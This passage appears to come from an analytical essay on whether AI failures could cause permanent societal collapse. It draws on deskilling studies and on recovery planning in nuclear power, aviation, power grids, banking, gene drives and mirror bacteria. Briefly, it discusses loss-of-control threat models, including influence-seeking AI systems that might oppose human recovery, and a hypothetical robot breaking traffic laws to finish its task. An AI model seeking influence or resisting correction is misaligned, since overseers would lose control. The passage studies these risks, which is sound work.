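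*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A major automation failure might interrupt that progress by giving people a strong reason to take work back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the two ideas in a single category, "gradual loss of control", which it classes as unintentional. But they require different evidence, as the table shows.

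| Account | AI that seeks influence | Unreliable AI | Why the loss would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow failure | Not needed | Not needed | People can no longer understand or correct the system |
| Christiano, sudden failure | Needed | Drives the cascade | Influence-seeking systems remain, and people have no fallback |
| Kasirzadeh | Not needed | Makes the collapse worse | Weakened institutions can't organise a recovery |
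| Kulveit and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Economies and states no longer need people |

None of these accounts explains how unreliability alone could cause a permanent loss. For that to happen, people would have to be unable to do the essential work themselves when the systems failed, and remain unable to do it afterward.

### The case that accidents stay recoverable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. Factory owners gained little from electric power for almost forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked.

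Much of their argument about accidents concerns incentives. A company that deploys error-prone AI usually suffers for it. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where companies can leave others to bear the harm from accidents, as American steamboat and meatpacking firms once did, governments have long known how to regulate them.

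Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that countries have little reason to join a race to the bottom, because a government that allows unsafe AI into its hospitals mostly harms its own citizens. They compare this with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and local fear of accidents held the industry back in many places.

Another argument is that an AI system has to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with a critical one. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they considered giving it control of a factory.

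These are good reasons to expect most accidents to be small, but they are less convincing for failures with a common cause. Unlike a reactor, a popular AI model runs in many countries at once, and CrowdStrike's faulty file showed that one company's update can stop airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour might cause catastrophic data loss, and the company could "take down civilization with it". They see this as a problem of concentrated power and recommend decentralisation. That would help, though probably less than they hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

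Success in less critical jobs is also limited evidence that an AI system will work in critical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly, but it also shows that a tool can be put to critical use before anyone discovers that it doesn't work. The harm was limited because doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves.

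In 2025, some observers had seen no rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is quickly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing people's ability to guard against the risks. If this is right, slow adoption offers less protection than it seemed to in 2025.

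This makes resilience more important, and it was already central to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of failures, more technical expertise in government and more competition among AI providers. This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict which system will fail. They exclude military AI from their analysis and regard Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

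Narayanan and Kapoor keep most of this position in their 2026 work. Both also worked on the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In the subtitle of a May essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, they urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Prioritising resilience is sensible, but if it is so neglected, a forecast that accidents will stay recoverable can't yet rely on it.

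### What past disasters suggest

Societies have recovered from much larger losses than any computer outage has caused, the best-known case being the Black Death. Recovery can also be fast. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that the typical bombed city regained its former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years.

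Other recoveries took far longer. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to tens of thousands after the western empire fell, and didn't reach a million again until the twentieth century. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write for roughly four centuries. Only a small group of scribes who kept palace accounts had used their script, Linear B, so the skill disappeared with the palaces. The Greeks eventually borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians.

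This record is evidence that large human societies are hard to destroy permanently. However, most people in medieval Europe could grow food, and their fields and tools still worked after the plague. In the United States today, fewer than 2% of workers farm, and they rely on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere. Japan rebuilt with outside help, and the Greeks had literate neighbours. A worldwide failure would leave fewer people able to help, so these cases are only indirect evidence about it.

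### A stock and a restart

A simple model shows how much depends on the fallback. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a region stores enough of something vital, such as water-treatment chemicals, to last S days at normal use. An AI failure stops the automated plant that makes them. Workers with older equipment can still supply a share m of normal demand, so each day uses up only 1 − m of a day's stock. The stock lasts:

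S / (1 − m) days

If the stock is 10 days and restarting the plant takes 14, the outcome depends on m:

| Share the fallback supplies (m) | Stock lasts | When the plant restarts on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 days | 11 days to spare |
| 0.3 | 14.3 days | Just in time |
| 0.1 | 11.1 days | Almost 3 days too late |
| 0 | 10 days | 4 days too late |

The region avoids a shortage during a 14-day failure if m is at least 1 − 10/14, or about 0.29. Nobody would notice if the fallback's m slipped from 0.6 to 0.1 while the plant was running normally, but a 14-day failure that would have been an inconvenience before the decline would be a disaster after it.

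People can also cut their use to a share d of normal, in which case the stock lasts S / (d − m) days. With a fallback of only 0.1, cutting use by a fifth from the first day makes the stock last 14.3 days, which is just enough. If they wait five days before cutting, they need to cut by almost 30%. Rationing can make up for a weak fallback, but this depends on people recognising early that the outage will be long.

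Running out for three days would be a disaster, but not yet a permanent one. For that, the shortage has to damage the repair itself. Suppose that each day of shortage delays the restart by k days, because repair workers fall ill or leave to look after their families. If the first gap between running out and restarting is g days, the total shortage x is the original gap plus the extra delay, x = g + kx, which gives:

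x = g / (1 − k)

If the gap is 2.9 days, the shortage lasts 5.8 days when k is 0.5 and 29 days when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each day of shortage adds at least another day of delay, and the region never restarts the plant on its own. If m is 0.6, there is no shortage, so k doesn't matter. Outside help would also break the loop, by lowering k or by supplying the chemicals directly.

The model is much simpler than a real place, which needs many interdependent stocks at once. Still, it shows that a small change in the fallback can make the difference between a delay and a disaster, and that an outage can last indefinitely only if its own effects prolong it.

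### Whether fallbacks decay as automation grows

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper on industrial plants and other automated processes, argues that people lose manual skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may no longer be good at running it. But operators have to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge also saw that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. The next generation would never have had those skills.

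In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. More reliable AI could therefore make failures rarer but harder to recover from. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. The paper is mostly argument, so it doesn't show how fast skills decay or how much skill remains.

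The most discussed measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used AI. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

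The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The drop appeared within months and is what one would expect if the doctors had come to rely on the AI. But the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. For example, the doctors may have been busier, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The study also can't show whether the decline would continue or how quickly practice would reverse it.

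Some skills last much better. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. People would need these mental skills most in an unfamiliar breakdown. The study is small, but it suggests that predicting how well a fallback will work requires considering different skills separately.

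Newer experiments bear on Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the task.

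*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers removed most of the harm. So the loss seems to depend heavily on how people use AI, which teachers and employers can influence. Both experiments tested people soon after they had learned something, so they show failures to form new skills but give little evidence about whether old ones decay.

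Evidence is much scarcer outside classrooms and clinics. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's effects. The paper draws on a literature review and on six interviews meant only as illustrations, so this is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a measured effect.

The detection rate in Poland fell by about a fifth of its original value. If the fallback in the stock model shrank by the same proportion, from 0.6 of demand to 0.47, the stock would last 19 days, which is still longer than the 14-day restart. Detecting growths is very different from making chemicals, so this compares only the size of the losses. On these numbers, skill would have to fall by more than half to cause a shortage.

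Losing the workers is probably a bigger danger than losing their skills. If a company keeps half of its manual workers and they work at half their old speed, m falls from 0.6 to 0.15 and the stock runs out on day 12. The fallback can shrink even if every worker stays and remains as skilled as before. Suppose automation lets the region double its use of the chemicals, and the region doubles its stock to match. The same crew then covers 0.3 of demand instead of 0.6, which leaves almost no margin.

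The premise that fallbacks decay is partly right. People can get worse at unaided work within months, and beginners who rely on AI can fail to learn it at all. But the argument for permanence depends on what share of an essential service people could supply by hand after years of automation, and no study cited here measures that. A company could estimate its own share by switching the automation off for a day and measuring how much of the service its staff can supply.

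### What separates a long disaster from a permanent one

Even losing the fallback completely doesn't make a collapse permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places under very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They also argue that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology. Survivors have recovered in the sense that matters here if they can feed themselves and keep a viable future open, even if they never rebuild automated payments.

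People can also recover more easily from a broken AI system than from a hostile one. If a system that runs a water network fails, people can disconnect it, and it won't resist while they learn to open the valves by hand. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would still be there and might oppose every attempt at recovery. A failure may also leave people with more control than before, because it gives them a reason to stop delegating. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't establish a permanent loss of human influence.

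An accident that people could recover from might still lead to permanent harm by causing a worse disaster. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a blackout leads to wars, and a large enough war could do damage that the original failure could not. An argument of this kind has to show that the AI failure would lead to such a war and that people couldn't recover from it.

Time matters too, because knowledge disappears with the people who hold it. If survivors restart a factory within ten years, some of them will remember how it worked. After sixty years, nearly all of those people will be dead, and their descendants will have only written records, many of them on computers that no longer run. Recovery would then probably be slower and might take centuries, as the return of writing to Greece did. To be permanent even on a timescale of thousands of years, the collapse would have to stop people from rediscovering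 what their ancestors worked out without computers.

For a collapse to be permanent, it would have to prevent recovery everywhere. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century and never recovered, but Norse people survived elsewhere. Suppose a worldwide collapse left 100 separate regions, each with a 10% chance of ever rebuilding. If those chances were independent, all the regions would fail in about one in 38,000 such collapses (0.9^100), and any region that rebuilt could help the others. But if every region needed the same lost skill or destroyed factory, the chance that all of them would fail would be close to 90%.

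## How recovery is assessed in nuclear power, aviation, power grids and banking

Some industries have to plan for failure. Their regulators ask what could break, what must keep working or recover, and why anyone should believe that it will.

| Field | What planners assume fails | What has to survive or return | Evidence in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Power supplies, pumps, then the reactor core | Cooling, then containment of radioactive material | Calculated accident rates, emergency plans |
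| Aviation | Any part, alone or with others | Safe flight and landing | Calculated failure rates, flight and simulator tests |
| Power grids | The whole network | Supply to customers | Restoration plans, tests of a few power stations |
| Banking | The bank itself | Payments, deposits and other essential services | Living wills, outage limits |

### Nuclear power

Engineers can't wait for enough reactor accidents to measure how often they happen, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the rate from the failure rates of the parts involved. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes PRA as a way to determine what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

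The usual tool is an event tree, which starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear plant loses outside electricity 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. The reactor stops, but its fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling. One time in 1,000, all the emergency diesel generators fail to start. The plant then has a few hours of battery power, and one time in ten the crew doesn't restore power before the batteries run out. If the core is damaged, the containment building fails early one time in ten.

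| Diesels | Power back in time | Containment | Result | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.03 |
| Fail | Yes | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.000027 |
| Fail | No | Holds | Core damage, mostly contained | 0.0000027 |
| Fail | No | Fails early | Large early release | 0.0000003 |

Adding the last two rows gives a core damage frequency of about once in 330,000 years. Recovery has its own branch in this tree, with a probability and a deadline. In 1988, after PRAs had shown how much risk came from total power loss, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to be able to cool its core for a set period without alternating current.

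Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated given the failures that come before it in the tree. Suppose a flood happens once in 1,000 years, cuts outside power, always disables the diesels, and half the time stops the crew from restoring power before the batteries die. Such a flood would add 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 core-damage accidents a year, over 160 times as many as the whole tree above. Something close to this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami flooded most of its diesel generators.

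The US benchmarks are one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and one large early release per 100,000. A release counts as early if it comes before authorities can protect the people nearby. The benchmarks stand in for safety goals under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. Siu and colleagues report that the average estimate in recent probabilistic risk assessments of American plants is one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, though estimates for individual plants range from about one in 10,000 to one in 250,000.

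The NRC also relies on defence in depth, which provides further layers of protection in case prevention fails. At Three Mile Island the containment held, and the plant released less than a millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. Evacuation, a later layer, began six hours into the Fukushima accident, about nine hours before the first release from Unit 1. At Chernobyl, evacuation began only after the release had started.

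The accident record looks worse than the predictions. One commonly cited count includes six core-melt accidents: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima.

| Basis | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Fukushima as three accidents | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 15,400 | 3,900 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 |
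| Average of recent US PRAs | | | 20,000 |

If the US average had applied to the whole world all along, the chance of four or more accidents by now would have been under 1%. But Siu and colleagues object that such comparisons treat all reactors as interchangeable, including Soviet designs, and ignore decades of improvements. The objection is fair, although it comes from staff of a regulator that relies on PRA. For American plants alone, a true rate of one in 20,000 would still have produced at least one accident about 17% of the time, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against that rate. We can't tell from the record whether today's estimates are right. Published error ranges for PRAs usually cover only uncertainty about the inputs, not errors in the model or accidents nobody thought of, so the real uncertainty is larger than those ranges suggest.

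After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, electricity generation recovered much faster than the land. The plant's three surviving reactors were all generating again within two years, and the last one ran until 2000. Ukraine still keeps about 2,600 square kilometres around the plant closed to ordinary settlement. Much of the contamination is caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about 40% of the original amount remained in 2026 and 1% will remain around 2186.

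Japan removed contaminated soil and reopened most of the evacuated land around Fukushima. But in 2025 about 300 square kilometres were still closed, and more than 20,000 of the roughly 165,000 people who had left were still officially evacuees. The plant held an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris, and engineers had removed less than a gram of it by the middle of that year.

The two US safety goals are based on deaths and cancers, so neither includes the loss of a town for a century. Finland and Canada come closer to measuring such a loss by defining a large release as 100 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137. Fukushima released about 110 times that amount and Chernobyl about 850 times.

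### Aviation

Aircraft engineers set a limit for each failure according to how bad it would be. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1*, an early circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers have to show by analysis, and where necessary by tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator, that a failure's probability stays within a limit tied to its consequences. The usual limits for large airliners are:

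| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The billion-hour figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. According to Sassofia's (2024) summary, European guidance describes a failure that meets this limit as one nobody expects in the whole operational life of all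 aircraft of a type. No manufacturer could confirm such a rate by test flying, so showing that a design meets the limit depends on calculation and on the severity class engineers choose for each failure.

That choice went badly wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing's engineers rated a false activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use a standard procedure to stop it.

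Because Boeing relied on pilots to recover from false activations, it could accept them 10,000 times as often as if each one caused a crash. The aircraft would still have met the one-in-a-billion limit only if crews failed to recover from at most one in 10,000 activations.

Investigators found false activations on three flights. On the first, in Indonesia in October 2018, an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out what to do, and they landed safely. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, killing 189 people. The third flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

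US investigators concluded that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the effects of the faulty sensor, including several simultaneous warnings. MCAS also activated repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as the procedure required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel far enough to bring the nose back up.

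The wider recovery was also slow to start. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Aviation's ability to stop an entire fleet is valuable, but regulators grounded the MAX worldwide only after the second crash. It returned to service in the United States 20 months later, with simulator training for pilots and software that compares both sensors.

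### Power grids

Most power stations need electricity to start because their pumps, fans and controls have to run first. If the whole grid loses power, operators depend on a few stations that can start without outside electricity, often hydroelectric plants with a small generator or battery. This process is called a black start. The first station sends power along a line to start a larger one, and operators reconnect customers in blocks. This creates separate electrical islands, which operators join once they are synchronized.

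The early stages are delicate because supply and demand have to match at every moment. Reconnecting a town that uses 10 megawatts raises demand by 10% on a 100-megawatt island, but by 0.04% on a national grid of 25,000 megawatts.

Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, when their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 and more than 50 million people lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel. Voltage in Spain rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disconnected in about 78 seconds.

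Both countries had automatic defences that cut off some customers when generation fell short. These worked as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for falling frequency, not a fast rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, calls the event the first of its kind. Planners had missed an important way for the system to fail, even in a mature industry whose physics is well understood.

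The restoration went better. ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary timeline:

| Time after the collapse | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | First power line from France back in use |
| 31 minutes | Connection with Morocco back in use |
| 3 hours 38 minutes | First Portuguese black start succeeds after failed attempts |
| 6 hours 3 minutes | First line between Spain and Portugal back in use |
| 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
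| About 15½ hours | Spain's transmission grid restored |

By 7:00 the next morning, power had been restored to 99.95% of demand in mainland Spain, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. The blackout also tested the first branches of the nuclear event tree, when Spain's nuclear plants lost outside power and their diesel generators started and ran the cooling.

This is strong evidence that a modern grid can recover from total collapse within a day, but much of the recovery relied on outside power. Attempts to restart from local power stations failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine reports that some black-start units were hard to start, local distributors and generators lost voice communications, and solar power that operators couldn't control disrupted the small, isolated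 sections of grid they were restarting. If France and Morocco had also lost power, the recovery would have depended entirely on restarting from local stations, the method that failed in these areas.

The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and communications that work for at least 24 hours without public telephone networks. These measures are inexpensive compared with a national blackout. The failed starts are a good reason to test equipment under real conditions rather than trust a written plan.

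### Banking

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks partly because their collapse would have stopped payments and lending. Regulators have since required the biggest banks to write living wills, which are plans for restructuring or closing a failed bank without using public money or interrupting essential services.

The main method is to make investors absorb the losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of deposits, 12 of bonds and 8 of shareholders' money. If it loses 10, the shareholders lose everything and the bank still owes 2 more than it has. The authorities can convert the bonds into shares, which leaves assets of 90, deposits of 80 and new capital of 10. The bank can then open on Monday with its deposits intact.

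Regulators use resolvability assessments to check whether a bank would have enough money, staff and information to carry out its plan. In 2016, US regulators told five of the largest American banks that their plans were not credible and had to be fixed.

Separate rules cover technical failures. British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, including the longest outage that customers and markets could bear. Firms must then test whether they could stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Under stricter international standards for payment and settlement systems, operators should plan to resume critical computer systems within two hours and complete the day's settlements by the end of that day. Planners can use limits like these without predicting what will cause an outage.

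Credit Suisse was the first very large test of a living will. Its customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022 and again in March 2023. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan to convert its bonds into shares. Instead, over a weekend, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in extra loans, the government promised to cover up to 9 billion of losses, and the regulator wrote off 16 billion francs of bonds. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

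Payments and deposits continued without interruption, and the state guarantees ended within months at no loss to taxpayers. The rescue therefore succeeded in keeping essential functions going. But the living will remained untested because the people in charge did not trust it enough to use it during a panic. Switzerland's finance minister argued that using it would probably have set off an international financial crisis, while the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later found that the plan had been workable.

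The rescue also left Switzerland with one giant bank, whose balance sheet is about twice the size of the national economy. No domestic rival is big enough to buy that bank if it fails, so the same kind of rescue could not be repeated.

### What carries over to AI

AI operators can borrow the idea of protecting functions with almost no changes. A hospital with automated dispensing can define the function as getting each patient the right medicine, so that it can switch the AI off and still perform the function by hand. It can also set a time limit, as banks do. Suppose patients can safely wait four hours. If staff take three hours to notice a fault, ten minutes to stop the system and two hours to set up manual dispensing, the total of 5 hours 10 minutes exceeds the limit. Halving the detection time would reduce the total to 3 hours 40 minutes without any improvement to the AI or the repair.

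The practice of rehearsing restarts also applies to AI systems. AI services that depend on each other may need something like a power grid's black start, with a list of what each service needs before it can run and at least one service that can start without the others. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for the second stage of their 2025 outage, and Facebook had never rehearsed losing its whole network. The failed starts in Spain and Portugal suggest that having a procedure isn't enough.

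A company that allows an AI system a higher error rate because it expects a person to catch the mistakes is making the same kind of assumption Boeing made with the 737 MAX. The company should measure how often reviewers actually catch mistakes under a normal workload, with confusing alarms, and without being told they are being tested.

Event trees apply less well to AI systems. A valve has a few ways to fail, and engineers have records of how often each one happens, but an AI agent with access to email, databases and payments can make mistakes that nobody has listed. Grid engineers also missed the overvoltage cascade, so the difference is one of degree, but it matters a lot because an event tree adds up only the risks that someone has listed.

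AI systems also change more often. An airliner flies for decades, and regulators review significant changes to it, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply. If a company needs six months of records to estimate a failure rate but changes its model every two months, its estimate will always include data from models it no longer uses.

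Detailed proposals now exist for adapting these methods to AI. Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from a survey of practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, but recovery isn't one of them. Pan and colleagues add two more, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability covers whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long that takes. Governability covers whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time.

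This is an improvement, because two agents with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how much of the damage people can undo. But Pan and colleagues propose what to measure without setting required values. AI still has no equivalent of the two-hour limit for payment systems or the US benchmark for core damage.

They also recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving an AI system more autonomy. This document would describe the system's job, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the evidence, and what would make that evidence out of date. Testers would inject faults, such as corrupted memory or broken tools, and check whether the faults are detected and contained and whether the system recovers. Irreversible actions would stay behind a separate control until that control had been shown to work in use.

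The worked example uses 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much further that their rate was lower, at about one per 12,000 miles against one per 1,700 for Zoox. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, while Waymo's showed no clear trend.

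For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues report that no public repository yet combines agents' failures with that information, so nobody can calculate failure rates for agents in ordinary use. Measuring recoverability would require even more data. The California records, for example, show when a car left autonomous mode, but the count doesn't show whether the person took over in time.

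## How regulators judge harm that cannot be undone, from gene drives to AI

Operators can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft, but some technologies cannot be stopped this way because they reproduce or stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. Before the first release, assessors have to work out what anyone could still do after a mistake.

### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. According to Science News' *Gene drives aren't ready for the wild, report concludes*, a gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome from the other parent, so more of the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive pests.

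The spread is easy to calculate in an ideal case. Suppose the copying always works, the drive does its carriers no harm, and the animals mate at random. If a share q of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, an animal can pass on an ordinary copy only if both of its own copies are ordinary, which has probability (1 − q)². The share of ordinary copies is therefore squared in every generation, and after n generations it is:

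(1 − q)^(2ⁿ)

If the drive starts in 0.1% of gene copies, it reaches 3% after five generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at about 0.1%. Real drives usually spread more slowly, because they often harm their carriers and some animals become resistant. But in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations, using a drive that makes females sterile.

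Once a drive passes the minimum share it needs to spread, it continues without help, as *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* warns. A drive released to remove an invasive mouse from an island could reach the places where that mouse belongs. Biologists have proposed several ways to limit or undo the spread:

- A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which drives only the next. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* compares the parts to fuel that runs out. Nothing drives the first part, so if its carriers keep mating with wild animals, a descendant ten generations later has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it (0.5^10). The later parts then stop spreading one by one.
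- A threshold drive spreads only if it starts in a large share of the population. People could in principle remove it by releasing enough wild animals to push it back below that share.
- A reversal drive is a second drive that overwrites the changes made by the first. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* also describes an "immunizing" drive, which alters the DNA that an unwanted drive would target.

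The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) describes reversal drives as "currently theoretical". *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (2020), from the EU's food safety authority, describes daisy-chain drives the same way. In 2021, a team stopped a drive in caged mosquitoes by adding mosquitoes that carried a gene to block it. But even a perfect reversal drive would restore only genes. It couldn't bring back a population that the first drive had eliminated, and it would itself be another self-spreading release.

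The committee concluded that gene drives were not ready for release and recommended testing them in stages. Researchers would first set target results, then work in laboratories and cages, run field trials in isolated places such as islands, make a series of open releases, and keep monitoring afterwards. They would move to the next stage only if the results met the targets. The committee also asked for both physical containment, such as a cage or an island, and biological or ecological confinement, such as a climate in which the animal can't survive the winter.

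*Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019) explains a limit of staging. Fully testing a self-propagating drive requires releasing it into a large wild population. If the drive works, it will cross borders, so a successful trial is also an irreversible deployment in countries that may not have agreed to it. The paper suggests testing the same genetic change in a daisy-chain version that stays local. The question is becoming practical, since SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* reported in November 2026 that gene-drive research was nearing Africa.

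### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has built one, and the scientists who warned about them thought it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 of these scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror cell. Immune systems recognise and break down invaders with molecules that fit them, much as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. Many of those molecules wouldn't fit a mirror bacterium, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against an infection. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might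 be unable to digest it.

The scientists judged that a mirror bacterium could plausibly survive in many environments. The best reason to think it would die out in the wild is that it would struggle to eat ordinary sugars, which have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and some ordinary bacteria can live on them. The scientists concluded that countermeasures such as mirror-image viruses and antibiotics might treat some patients but probably couldn't protect whole ecosystems. They also didn't trust built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories, because these could fail or someone could remove them.

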